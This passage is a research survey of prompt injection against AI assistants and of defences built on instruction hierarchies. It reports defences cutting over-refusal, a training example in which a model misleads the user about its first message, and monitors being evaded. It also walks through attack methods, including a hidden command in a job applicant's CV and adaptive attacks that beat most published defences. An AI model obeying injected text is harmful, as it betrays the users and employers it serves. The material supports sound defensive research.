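Results on real injections supported the causal account less well. In simulated office tasks using the messaging service Slack, attacks on Qwen succeeded 34.6% of the time, and pushing the hidden states back along *d* made almost no difference. A direction computed from earlier successful and failed attacks lowered the rate to 21.2%, but directions learned from one source of text, such as Slack messages, worked poorly on others. A fixed edit of this kind also did not stop attackers who adapted to it. On Llama-3.1-8B, they succeeded 26.3% of the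 time without the edit and 27.4% with it.

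## How are models trained to rank instructions by source?

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (April 2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models to rank instructions by source. They argued that models often give a stranger's text the same priority as the developer's, and that this is a main cause of prompt injection, jailbreaks and system prompt extraction. They compared such a model to a computer that runs every program in kernel mode, with full control of the machine. Their ranking put the system message first, then the user's message, then the model's own output, and tool output last.

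A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction when it fits the higher-ranked ones. If the system message sets up a bot to sell cars and a user asks it to speak Spanish, the bot should comply because the request fits its purpose. Wallace and colleagues called such an instruction aligned. A misaligned instruction either conflicts with a higher-ranked one or is unrelated to it, as when a user asks the car bot to explain a physics equation. The model should ignore a misaligned instruction where it can, and refuse if it can't otherwise proceed.

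The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on both aligned and misaligned instructions. For aligned instructions, a language model wrote compound requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split them into parts. The researchers placed the parts at different ranks and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer the whole request. For misaligned instructions, they trained it to give the answer it would have given if it had never seen the lower-ranked text.

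To cover web browsing, the researchers trained a second model to plant commands in search results and rewarded it whenever the first model followed them. As a simplification for that version, they treated every instruction that appeared during browsing or tool use as misaligned.

The training improved resistance to system prompt extraction by 63%. It also improved resistance to jailbreaks by more than 30%, even though the training data contained no jailbreaks. The model also refused or ignored some harmless requests, but the researchers expected more data to fix this.

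Acting as if an instruction weren't there can also make a model say false things. In one training example, a user asks what the first message of the chat contains, and the target answer falsely says that the user's own message is the first. This protects the system prompt, but a plain refusal would do so without deceiving the user.

### The published rankings

OpenAI later added a developer role between system and user, and its Model Spec now sets out the ranking, which OpenAI calls the chain of command, in detail. OpenAI published the current version on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the Model Spec has been reorganized around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. The chain of command now falls under that value, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI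 sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new spec with the previous version and finds the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged", so the rule that tool output has no authority by default probably still stands. The list of risks now has a separate entry for manipulation by third parties, where the old list had a general one for harmful instructions.

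The Model Spec ranks OpenAI's own policies as well as incoming messages. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, gives two examples. A user's request for help with a bomb conflicts with a safety rule that no user or developer can override. If a user asks the model to insult them, the model should generally comply, because the request conflicts only with a low-ranked default against abuse.

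The October revision moved the principle of controlling an action's side effects from root level, where nobody can override it, to user level, where a user can explicitly set it aside. Mowshowitz reports an AI model's opinion that this makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. But text that the model mistakes for the user's could now set the principle aside too, so this protection depends on the model correctly identifying who wrote an instruction.

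Anthropic's equivalent document for its Claude models is a constitution. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Bolliger and Jäger, 2026) describes the company's usage policy and constitutional principles as a hierarchy similar to OpenAI's. Mowshowitz emphasizes that the Model Spec consists of principles and rules of action, while the constitution stresses character and virtue. Explicit rules about whose instructions take priority are easier to turn into tests that a program can grade, and OpenAI has trained models on such tests.

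### The rule as a formula

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a paper from OpenAI, state the ranking as a procedure. Start with *P*<sub>0</sub>, the set of all possible responses, and write *D<sub>i</sub>* for the responses that would satisfy the *i*-th role, counting down from the system. The procedure keeps a set of permitted responses and updates it at each role:

$$P_i = \begin{cases} P_{i-1} \cap D_i & \text{if the two sets share a response} \\ P_{i-1} & \text{if they share none} \end{cases}$$

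The symbol ∩ means the responses that two sets share. A role's demand therefore counts only if some response can satisfy it along with everything kept so far. Suppose the system message allows only English, the user asks for a reply in French, and a web page the model has opened contains an instruction to link to a certain site.

| Role | Demand | Can any permitted response meet it? | Responses still permitted |
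|---|---|---|---|
| System | English only | Yes | Those in English |
| User | Reply in French | No | Those in English |
| Tool | Include the link | Yes | Those in English with the link |

The first two rows work as intended, though the formula needs some interpretation. If the user asks for a French summary of a CV, the role's demand as a whole is impossible to meet, but dropping all of it would lose the summary too. Guo and colleagues write that the model ignores the conflicting instructions, which suggests checking each instruction separately. The user would then get a summary in English. In a prompt for a monitoring model, they also specify that the later of two conflicting instructions of equal rank wins. The formula gives that result only if it takes each role's latest instruction first.

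The third row is a more serious problem. The request for a link doesn't contradict anything, so the formula, read literally, requires the model to include the link. Wallace and colleagues give a request for a link as an example from their automated attacker. Many injections have the same form, because an attacker often wants something extra and doesn't need to stop the original task. Ben's CV could include an instruction to send an invitation to a friend of his as well. The formula would allow this unless the employer had thought to forbid it.

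Guo and colleagues surely don't intend this, since they call tool messages untrusted and test whether their model ignores commands in them. But the formula alone doesn't define resistance to prompt injection, because it only settles conflicts, and a stranger's instruction can be harmful without conflicting with another instruction.

The 2024 proposal avoided the problem by classifying unrelated instructions as misaligned. The Model Spec avoids it by giving tool output no authority by default. In the formula, a tool's set *D<sub>i</sub>* would then contain every possible response, so nothing in a web page could narrow the choice. Siu and colleagues' source authorization test would also reject the link, because a stranger asked for it.

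Either fix needs more information than a role tag provides, because the scoring guide in the shared folder and the CVs have the same rank. The model has to infer from the recruiter's request that it may follow instructions in the guide but not in the CVs.

### Training against an attacker that revises its messages

Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several responses to a prompt, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. They started with GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model. Each training task had an instruction from a high-ranked role, a blank space for a lower-ranked message, and a short Python program to score the response. The instructions included never revealing a PIN and using the word "kiwi" in every reply.

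The tasks are simple so that a failure is evidence of how the model ranks instructions. If the high-ranked instruction were a hard puzzle, a model could fail because it couldn't solve the puzzle, and the score would teach it little about which source to obey. The tasks also have to stay simple under attack, or an attacker could make the model fail by turning a small counting exercise into a count of thousands of words.

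A program scores the responses because a language model used as a judge can be fooled, and the model in training might learn to get high scores from the judge without following the ranking. The program checks only whether the response follows the high-ranked instruction, which the researchers fix in advance, so its score stays valid whatever the lower-ranked message contains. This rules out subjects such as jailbreaks, where no short program can decide whether a response is acceptable. A language model wrote the tasks and their grading programs. The researchers tested each program on sample responses that should pass or fail, then reviewed the tasks by hand.

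Another language model, without safety training, fills in the blank with a conflicting message. It tries the message on the current version of GPT-5-Mini, checks whether the response passed, and revises the message until it succeeds or runs out of attempts. The attacking model never changes, but its attacks get harder as training goes on because each one has to work against an improved GPT-5-Mini. A fixed list of attacks would become easy once GPT-5-Mini had learned it.

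The other tasks would still reward a model that refused every suspicious request, since a refusal never reveals a PIN. The last group therefore contains harmless requests that the attacker has reworded to look forbidden. In one, the high-ranked message gives the model a password and states that it isn't confidential, so refusing to share it counts as a failure.

Guo and colleagues measured what this group contributes by training a model without it. Average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the model refused too much, which the robustness score alone would not show. Its score for answering legitimate requests in the ranking tests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and its helpfulness in safety-related conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

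### What the training achieved

The table compares GPT-5-Mini before and after the full training. Robustness is the share of prompts on which the model follows the higher-ranked instruction.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness over 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Robustness against human attackers who revise their attempts | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| Robustness when system and developer conflict | 86% | 86% |
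| Robustness when developer and user conflict | 83% | 95% |
| Resistance to a fixed set of injections against agents | 44% | 100% |
| Resistance to CyberSecEval 2, a public security test | 88% | 91% |
| Unsafe behaviour | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Win rate in chat against OpenAI's older o1 model | 71% | 66% |

The model also improved on tasks quite unlike those in its training. Unsafe behaviour fell when the researchers put a safety policy in the system prompt, probably because a harmful user request then conflicts with a higher-ranked instruction, and the model had learned to resolve such conflicts. The result for injections against agents is the most relevant to the recruiting assistant, since those attacks tried to make an agent do things like send malicious emails. But OpenAI had collected the attacks beforehand and didn't revise them in response to the trained model.

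The human attackers did revise their attacks. They were 127 paid remote workers, and those who broke a given combination of model and task type shared a bounty, usually $510. They averaged 52 attempts per task against the trained model and 33 against the original, but still succeeded much less often against the trained model. However, they attacked the kinds of tasks used in training, such as guarding a PIN, rather than an assistant with a mailbox. When Guo and colleagues trained a new attacking model against the finished defender, the attacker's success rate climbed steadily.

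The model got better at handling conflicts between system and user messages and between developer and user messages, but not between system and developer messages. The paper doesn't explain why. A model that had learned the ranking as a general principle should have improved on all three pairs, so it may have learned something narrower, such as giving less weight to user messages.

The trained model did worse in ordinary conversation. Its scores on hard science and mathematics questions hardly changed, but besides the lower win rate, a measure of how well users like its style fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Guo and colleagues call these losses slight. The losses are probably worth accepting for an agent that constantly reads strangers' text, but a company with a general chatbot might hesitate.

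Training also made some simpler defences less useful. The sandwich defence, which repeats the high-ranked instruction after the untrusted text, made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust with a small loss of ability. Such defences added little robustness to the trained model but reduced its ability more, and some made it less robust.

### Preference training against injected text

Other researchers have focused on the lowest boundary in the ranking, between a trusted prompt and untrusted data. StruQ, the defence with reserved separator tokens, trained models to answer the real prompt in examples that had a command planted in the data. Its successor, SecAlign, also included the answer to the planted command, labelled as the one to avoid.

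SecAlign uses a method called direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers. For an input *x* with a wanted answer *y<sub>w</sub>* and an unwanted answer *y<sub>l</sub>*, training minimizes

$$-\log \sigma(\beta\,\Delta r), \qquad \Delta r = \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}$$

Here *π* is the probability that the model now gives an answer, and *π*<sub>0</sub> is the probability that it would have given that answer before this training. The constant *β* sets the scale, and *σ* is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. If training doubles the probability of the wanted answer and halves that of the unwanted one, the ratio of the two probabilities grows fourfold and Δ*r* is log 4, or about 1.39. A larger Δ*r* lowers the quantity that training minimizes.

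StruQ trained the model only on examples of what to write, while SecAlign also trains it to be less likely to obey the attacker. Bolliger and Jäger cite SecAlign's finding that the gap in log-probability between the desired answer and the one that obeys the attacker was 2.8 times as large under DPO as with example answers alone.

The choice of unwanted answers also affects what the model learns. Gong, Wang and Liu (2026), in *LOCALALIGN*, examined Meta-SecAlign, a later version of SecAlign. In one of its training examples, the prompt asks for a true-or-false answer on whether a weather forecast is sunny, and the planted command asks for a multiplication. The wanted answer is "True" and the unwanted one is "98". A model can learn to avoid "98" because a number is obviously out of place, without learning anything about where the command came from. This shortcut is similar to those Wang and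 colleagues found.

Real attackers often want an answer that still fits the user's task. A seller wants a shopping assistant to recommend Product 3 instead of Product 1, and Ben wants a score of 9 instead of 6. Gong and colleagues therefore had a language model write planted commands whose answers are wrong but close to the right one, such as a question about rain whose answer is "False". In training, they gave more weight to the pairs of right and wrong answers that were closest. They also required the wrong answer to be a direct reply to the planted command. Otherwise the model might learn to keep its answer the same whenever the data changes, and so give every CV the same score.

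They could have searched for harder wordings of the planted command instead, but estimated that training would then require more than 10,000 times as much computation. Changing the answers also helped against attacks that search for wording. On Qasper, a set of questions about research papers, attacks written without such a search succeeded 45% of the time against Meta-SecAlign and 7% against the new model. When the attacks took the defence into account, the rates were 56% and 9%. These tests used two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

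### Preference training with five ranks

StruQ and SecAlign separate only two kinds of text. In June 2026, Bolliger and Jäger extended preference training to five ranks: the platform's policies, the developer's system prompt, a user's saved settings, the user's message, and data or tool output. Their roughly 8,700 training examples cover conflicts between all ten pairs of ranks. About 2,000 of these contain harmless instructions that the model should follow, to discourage needless refusals.

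They also changed how hard training pushes on each pair. Ordinary DPO treats every violation alike, but Bolliger and Jäger regard a tool output that overrides the platform's policy as more dangerous than one that overrides a user. They number the ranks from 0 at the top to 4 at the bottom. If rank *i* should win and rank *j* is the attacker, training minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,\Delta r - \delta(i,j)\bigr), \qquad \delta(i,j) = \alpha\,(j-i)(4-i)$$

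The margin *δ* is an extra amount by which the wanted answer has to outscore the unwanted one. It grows with the distance between the two ranks and with the importance of the rank under attack. With the paper's settings of *α* = 0.3 and *β* = 0.1, a tool output that attacks the platform's policy gets a margin of 0.3 × 4 × 4 = 4.8, while one that attacks the user's message gets 0.3 × 1 × 1 = 0.3.

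Training aims for a Δ*r* of at least *δ*/*β*, which is 48 for the platform's policy and 3 for the user's message. The ratio of the wanted answer's probability to the unwanted one's should therefore grow by a factor of at least *e*<sup>48</sup>, or about 7 × 10<sup>20</sup>, for the policy and at least *e*<sup>3</sup>, or about 20, for the message. Such factors are possible because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

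With the new margins, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct followed the ranking more reliably than it did with ordinary DPO, and made half as many needless refusals. The researchers also added a learned signal to every token to show its rank, and found that it mainly affected how readily the model refused, not how accurately it resolved conflicts. A model trained on five ranks instead of three handled more kinds of conflict but was less specialized.

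The margins fit a platform's priorities better than a user's. The smallest of the ten margins applies when a tool output attacks the user's message, the usual form of indirect prompt injection. If Ben's hidden line contradicts the employer's scoring rules, the training margin is 2.7. If it contradicts only the recruiter's request, the margin is 0.3, even if the line makes the assistant forward every applicant's CV to a stranger.

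## How often do current models still obey the wrong source?

Anthropic and OpenAI now publish attack success rates for many of their models, usually in a system card, which describes a model's abilities, risks and safety tests. Many of the 2026 rates are close to zero, but they are hard to interpret because the same model can resist every attack in one test and fail most of the time in another.

### Published attack success rates

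Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, is a clear example. VentureBeat took these figures from its system card:

| Setting | Attempts allowed | Extra safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted coding environment | 200 | Off | 0% |
| Operating a computer through its screen, with extended reasoning | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| The same | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| The same | 200 | On | 57.1% |

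At least one of 200 attempts on the screen-based agent succeeded in 78.6% of test cases. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one would almost certainly succeed in each case, so the odds must have varied a lot between cases. The safeguards helped, but an attacker who kept trying still got through more than half the time.

Later Claude models did much better. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, improved on Opus 4.8 most clearly in resisting injection while coding, using a computer and browsing. According to The Decoder, no attack succeeded against the browsing agent in 129 test scenarios. On a broader benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 2.8% against Claude Fable 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

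Zero successes in 129 scenarios is a strong result, but the true rate may not be zero. If attacks worked in 2.3% of such scenarios, a test of 129 would still show no successes about one time in twenty, since 0.977<sup>129</sup> is about 0.05. This calculation also assumes that future attacks resemble the ones in the test.

Anthropic has reported further progress since then. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, one model with two levels of safeguards, reported that Mythos 5.1 was the company's most robust model so far on an external benchmark of indirect injection. Three weeks later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it included. It also described Opus 5.5 as more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions, so progress on injection tests doesn't guarantee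 progress on every kind of hostile request.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures for attacks on GPT-5.6. Direct attacks succeeded about 0.05% of the time, while attacks that arrived through tools and outside content succeeded between 2.94% and 3.77% of the time, roughly 60 to 75 times as often. An injection in Ben's CV would be an indirect attack of this kind. In September 2026, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

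The Opus 4.6 figures show that a difference in tasks, attempts or safeguards could easily produce a gap as large as the one between Opus 5 (2.0%) and GPT-5.6 (2.94%), so these rates don't establish that Claude is safer. Google's card for Gemini 3 is even harder to compare, because VentureBeat found no absolute rates in it.

A public competition tested 13 models from several companies under the same rules. Its 464 participants made 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on these models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3%. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both of which now have successors. To count as a success, an attack also had to leave no trace in the agent's final reply. In the recruiter's case, the assistant would send Ben's invitation and then report only the day's scoring, as usual.

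### Why fixed tests flatter a defence

Many prompt injection tests use a fixed list of attacks. Suppose a developer tries 1,000 attack texts on a model, finds that 100 of them work, and trains the model until none do. The measured success rate of the attacks falls from 10% to zero, even if the model has only memorized those 100 wordings.

An adaptive attack removes this advantage, because the attacker sees how the defence responds and revises the text accordingly. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve published defences this way. Some added wording to the prompt to mark or repeat the trusted instructions. Some, including StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, trained the model to resist attacks. Others filtered the input for attacks or relied on a check whose details the attacker wasn't supposed to know. A few of the twelve were designed against jailbreaks rather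 than injections.

Most of the twelve defences originally had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original measurements may have been accurate, but they measured resistance to attackers who took no account of the defence. They are useful for judging the risk from careless attackers, who may be the majority, but much less useful for judging the risk from someone with a good reason to get into a particular company's mailbox.

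Fixed tests can also mislead because attacks don't transfer well between models. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, ran automated attacks in AgentDojo, a public test environment with simulated office, banking, travel and Slack accounts. Each of the 80 test cases paired a user's task with an attacker's goal, and a program checked whether the agent had carried out the attacker's action, such as sending an email.

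The researchers' best automated attacker needed to see only the agent's responses. It succeeded 45.2% of the time against the small open model Qwen3-4B and about 5% of the time against GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025. Attacks developed on small models did not carry over to GPT-5, so a test set made of those attacks would have missed the weakness exposed by an attack aimed at GPT-5.

Hofer and colleagues also report a 30% success rate against GPT-5 within four independent attempts. Four attempts at 5% each can't succeed in more than 20% of cases, so the 5% and 30% figures probably don't count the same attempts. The 30% figure suggests that repetition helps the attacker a good deal, but it is less reliable as a precise rate.

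Two of their other results make a fixed score less reassuring. Stronger attacking models wrote more effective injections, so a defence can become weaker in practice while its score on an old list of attacks stays the same. Attacks the researchers developed across many tasks also worked at least as well as attacks written for a single known task, so an applicant like Ben is at little disadvantage if he has never seen the employer's prompt.

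### Three ways to break the ranking

An attack success rate, fixed or adaptive, doesn't show what went wrong in the model. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, tried to find out by reading the reasoning that some models write before they answer. They begin with 𝓘, the set of all instructions in the context, each with the rank of the message it came from. The model should obey only the active ones:

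$$\mathcal{A} = \mathcal{I} \setminus \{\, i \in \mathcal{I} : \text{some } j \in \mathcal{I} \text{ outranks } i \text{ and conflicts with it} \,\}$$

The symbol ∖ means "leaving out". Kariyappa and Suh's formula resembles the one from Guo and colleagues but uses a broader definition of conflict, under which an instruction also conflicts with a higher-ranked one if it goes beyond what the higher-ranked party authorized. A web page's unrelated request for a link would therefore be left out, although it contradicts nothing.

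Suppose the system message allows only English and the user asks for French. A model that wrongly answers in French may have failed at any of three points:

- **Identification.** Its reasoning leaves out the English rule or misstates it.
- **Conflict resolution.** Its reasoning mentions both instructions but lets the French request win.
- **Response realization.** Its reasoning concludes that the answer must be in English, and the answer is in French anyway.

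To see how often each occurs, the researchers adapted IHEval, a test of conflicts between a system instruction and a user's message. They inserted zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between the two, each a user message and a reply. The conflict stayed the same, so any change in compliance had to come from the added conversation.

At each length, 541 examples concerned visible rules, such as word counts, capital letters or forbidden words. Another 1,860 concerned safety, with users trying to extract protected text or gain access. The researchers ran Gemma-4-31B-IT, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 once on every example. A program checked whether each answer complied. When one didn't, a language model used the reasoning and a description of the conflict to identify the earliest point of failure.

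Compliance generally fell as the conversation grew, and the kind of failure changed. With nothing inserted, most of Qwen's failures on the visible rules came from ranking the instructions wrongly. In longer conversations, its reasoning more often left out the system instruction. Gemma shifted in the same direction but failed much less often.

Results differed on the safety examples. Gemma almost always complied, regardless of conversation length. Qwen failed more often, mainly because it ranked the instructions wrongly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed slightly more as conversations grew, and in most of its failures, its reasoning had reached the right decision. In one such failure described in the paper, the system message gave the model a secret access code and told it not to reveal the code. When a user asked it to describe its instructions in a different format, the model reasoned that the code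 must not appear but included it in the answer.

These categories provide some evidence against the claim that role confusion causes nearly all failures. Kariyappa and Suh count a trace that attributes an instruction to the wrong source as a failure of conflict resolution, so that category should dominate everywhere if the claim were true, and it doesn't. The evidence is only moderate because written reasoning may not reflect the computation that produced the answer. A model could write "the user asks" about a piece of text while its hidden states represent the text as something else. Kariyappa and Suh treat the reasoning as diagnostic evidence, not an infallible record. The conflicts were also between system and user messages, so they may not match the failures that occur when the conflicting text comes from a tool.

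### Detecting a conflict without acting on it

A simpler test on Gemma-4-31B-IT produced the sharpest result. The system message told the model to answer only in English, and the last message asked for a reply in French, with harmless chat in between. The model kept to English 61.7% of the time when one exchange was inserted and 0% of the time when eight were.

The researchers then gave the same model the same conversations but asked it only to check for a problem. It detected the conflicting request with almost perfect accuracy at every conversation length and was just as good at recognizing that a French answer broke the rule. So the model could still find the English instruction and compare it with the request, but the instruction no longer controlled its output when its task was simply to reply.

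The detection question gives the model some help by reminding it to look for earlier rules. In ordinary use, the latest message contains no such reminder. It seems that Gemma could apply the ranking when that was the whole task, but didn't reliably apply it while doing something else. So if an employer asks the recruiting assistant whether it should obey commands in CVs and gets the right answer, the employer has learned little about what it will do with the next CV. However, the test covers only one model and one artificial conflict, and a drop all the way to zero may be unusual.

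The result also complicates the earlier finding by Ye and colleagues that text near the beginning of the context registered most strongly as system text. Here the English rule stayed at the beginning throughout, and only its distance from the final request grew, so being first evidently didn't protect it. Perhaps the rule still registered as system text but had less influence on an answer that began thousands of words later, or perhaps the many user messages in between made following the user the more likely continuation. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

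If a model can detect conflicts when asked, developers can have it check every time. Kariyappa and Suh built two training-free monitors on this idea. The input monitor runs alongside the main model and checks whether the latest lower-ranked message conflicts with a higher-ranked instruction. If it does, the software discards the draft answer, adds a warning after the message and starts again. This adds little delay when there is no conflict, but it can't catch a model that reasons correctly and then breaks the rule. The output monitor reviews the finished draft and has the model rewrite it if necessary. It can catch all three kinds of failure, but it adds a step to every request.

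Across Gemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3, the better monitor cut failures on the visible rules by 81% to 99%. In AgentDojo, the attack success rate on Gemma fell from 3.69% to zero, and the agent remained as useful. But the gain again depended on the attacker. For GPT-5.3, the reduction was 86% against fixed attacks and 45% against adaptive ones. Detection was near-perfect in the language test, but nobody was trying to disguise the conflict there, and an attacker's text can also influence the monitor that reads it.

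### How general is the pattern?

A much larger comparison also found that following the ranking takes more than one skill. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations, five times each, on 2,323 conflicts. In one group, the user's message challenged a system instruction, and in the other, text returned by a tool was meant to change how the model carried out the user's request. It also included 365 scenarios with no conflict, to check whether the models could do the underlying tasks.

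Overall compliance ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. It averaged 84.6% when the conflict came from the user and 69.6% when it came from a tool, and a model that did well on the first could do poorly on the second. A model that reliably obeys the system prompt over stubborn users may therefore be a poor choice for an agent that reads documents and web pages.

Several models were also better at resisting injected text that asked for unauthorized tool actions than injected text that asked them to change the language or facts of an answer. In the recruiting assistant, such a model might refuse to send Ben an unauthorized invitation but still misreport his experience to the recruiter.

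The average failure rate of about 30% for tool output doesn't contradict the 2% or 3% in the system cards, because McCauley and colleagues included weaker models and gave each category of requirement equal weight. A model can lose points for obeying an injected request to write in capitals, and many of these failures would be harmless in practice. But the scenarios come from templates and don't adapt to the model, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well a model resists attacks tailored to it.

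The researchers also varied how strongly the system prompt warned the model. In the tool scenarios, the prompt contained no warning, a brief statement that tool output was untrusted, or a detailed warning about injection. Stronger wording helped some models, but the benefit depended on the model and on how the injected text arrived. Similarly, Gemma's answers in the language test didn't always follow the rule, even when the rule was available. Each scenario had only one user message, so the benchmark can't confirm the effect of a long conversation.

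Evidence of another kind comes from changing a model's calculations while it runs. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, gave models two incompatible instructions, one in the system message and one in the user's. In a typical failure, attention concentrated on the user's instruction, especially in the later layers. Their method, V-Steer, therefore adjusts how much each instruction contributes to attention's weighted sums. It turns the output of a head, one of the parallel sums in a layer, into

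$$o = \sum_t \alpha_t\, m_t\, v_t$$

Here *α<sub>t</sub>* is the attention weight on position *t* and *v<sub>t</sub>* is the information that position passes on, as before. The new factor *m<sub>t</sub>* is above 1 for the higher-ranked instruction, below 1 for the conflicting one, and 1 for everything else. For each head, the method estimates how much each instruction pushes the model towards the first word of its response. It edits only the heads in which the lower-ranked instruction pushes harder.

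In the earlier example, a trusted token with a weight of 0.12 pushed towards rejection, and an untrusted token with a weight of 0.88 pushed towards approval. Scaling their contributions by 3 and 0.2 respectively changes them to 0.36 and about 0.18, so the mixture now favours rejection. The method doesn't change the attention weights, which lets it run at close to normal speed.

The table shows how often three models followed the system instruction when it came with an ordinary task. The middle column shows the results when the system message had an added sentence stating that the model must always follow the instruction.

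| Model | No intervention | Insistent sentence | V-Steer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.6% | 10.8% | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.1% | 11.8% | 73.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.9% | 31.7% | 92.0% |

All three models could evidently read and follow the system instruction, since they did so once information already present in the network was amplified. This fits the language test, where the rule was also available but lacked influence. However, these are older models, and the conflicts were simple, with no attacker trying to defeat the edit. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, fixed edits to hidden states did not stop adaptive attackers.

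V-Steer increases the influence of whichever text the operator selects, so the correct ranking comes from outside the model. The results therefore don't show that the models had worked out which instruction deserved priority. In another experiment, Zeng and colleagues put both instructions in the user's message, attributing one to a senior person, such as a chief executive, and the other to a junior person, such as an intern. When they used V-Steer to strengthen the junior person's instruction, Llama-3.1-8B followed the senior person's instruction 14.9% of the time, down from 42.1%.

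To weaken only the injected command, the operator would also need a way to find it. The software can identify Ben's CV as tool output, but weakening the whole CV would weaken his work history along with the hidden command.

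## Could a redesigned model separate trusted from untrusted text perfectly?

The software around the recruiting assistant can identify Ben's CV as text from a stranger, but in a standard model only the role tags carry that information into the network. Researchers have therefore built models in which the software labels every token with its source and the label directly changes the calculation. Ben can't alter these labels by rewording his CV. Researchers disagree about whether this could ever separate trusted from untrusted text perfectly, partly because two papers from 2026 offer proofs that certain kinds of defence can't be complete.

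### Measuring separation

Zverev and colleagues measure instruction-data separation with SEP, a set of 9,160 pairs of instructions and data. To each pair they add a probe, an unrelated instruction whose answer is easy to recognize. For the recruiting assistant, a probe might ask for the capital of France, and the tester would search the output for "Paris". The probe appears once among the instructions, where the model should carry it out, and once in the data, where it shouldn't. The separation score is

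$$\frac{\text{probes carried out among the instructions but not in the data}}{\text{probes carried out among the instructions}}$$

The score leaves out any probe that the model ignores even when it appears among the instructions, because ignoring that probe in the data isn't evidence that the model separates instructions from data. A model that carries out very few instructions of any kind can therefore still score well, so Zverev and colleagues also report how often the model carries out the instructions it should.

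The score is an average over fixed, harmless probes, so it doesn't show how often a determined attacker would succeed.

### Rotating the data

ASIDE, the design by Zverev and colleagues, gives each token one embedding for use in instructions and another for use in data. The instruction version is the ordinary row from the embedding table. To get the data version, the model splits that row into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees:

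$$(x_1, x_2) \;\to\; (-x_2, x_1)$$

If the row for "approve" begins with the pair (0.3, 0.8), the data version begins with (−0.8, 0.3). The two pairs are at right angles because 0.3 × (−0.8) + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0. An embedding of 2,560 numbers has 1,280 such pairs, so the employer's "approve" and Ben's "approve" enter the first layer as perpendicular vectors of the same length. Every word in the CV rotates in the same way, so the words keep their positions relative to one another. "Approve" is as close to "accept" as before, and the model can reuse much of what it has already learned about language.

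The rotation is fixed and adds no trainable parameters, but the model still has to learn to interpret it. The researchers fine-tuned six open models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, on about 52,000 ordinary examples with no attacks. They compared each with a standard version that was trained the same way and used special tokens to mark the instructions and the data. ASIDE raised the separation score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points, with the smallest gain for Llama 2 7B and the largest for Mistral 7B.

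Mistral's gain is less impressive than it looks because the model carried out only 25.3% of the instructions it should have, down from 45.0%, although it did slightly better on a broader test of its answers. Llama 3.1 8B reached a separation score of 83.1%, which means that of the probes it carried out when they were placed among the instructions, it still carried out about one in six when they were placed in the data.

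Zverev and colleagues also tested an earlier design, instructional segment embedding (ISE), which adds a learned list of numbers to every data embedding instead of rotating it. The table shows average attack success rates across the six models. BIPIA's attacks are instructions hidden in material such as emails, web pages and code. The StruQ attacks are meant to make the model print a particular word, and some imitate the end of the model's answer and the start of a new request.

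| Attacks | Standard | Learned offset (ISE) | Rotation (ASIDE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7% | 12.3% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code | 15.3% | 14.6% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, injection after the data | 45.6% | 46.2% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, injection before and after the data | 45.0% | 50.8% | 36.0% |

The averages combine very different results. When the injection came after the data, ASIDE cut the rate from 47.0% to 8.1% on Qwen3 8B, but only from 43.3% to 41.3% on Llama 3.1 8B. The rate for the standard version of Qwen3 8B varied widely between runs.

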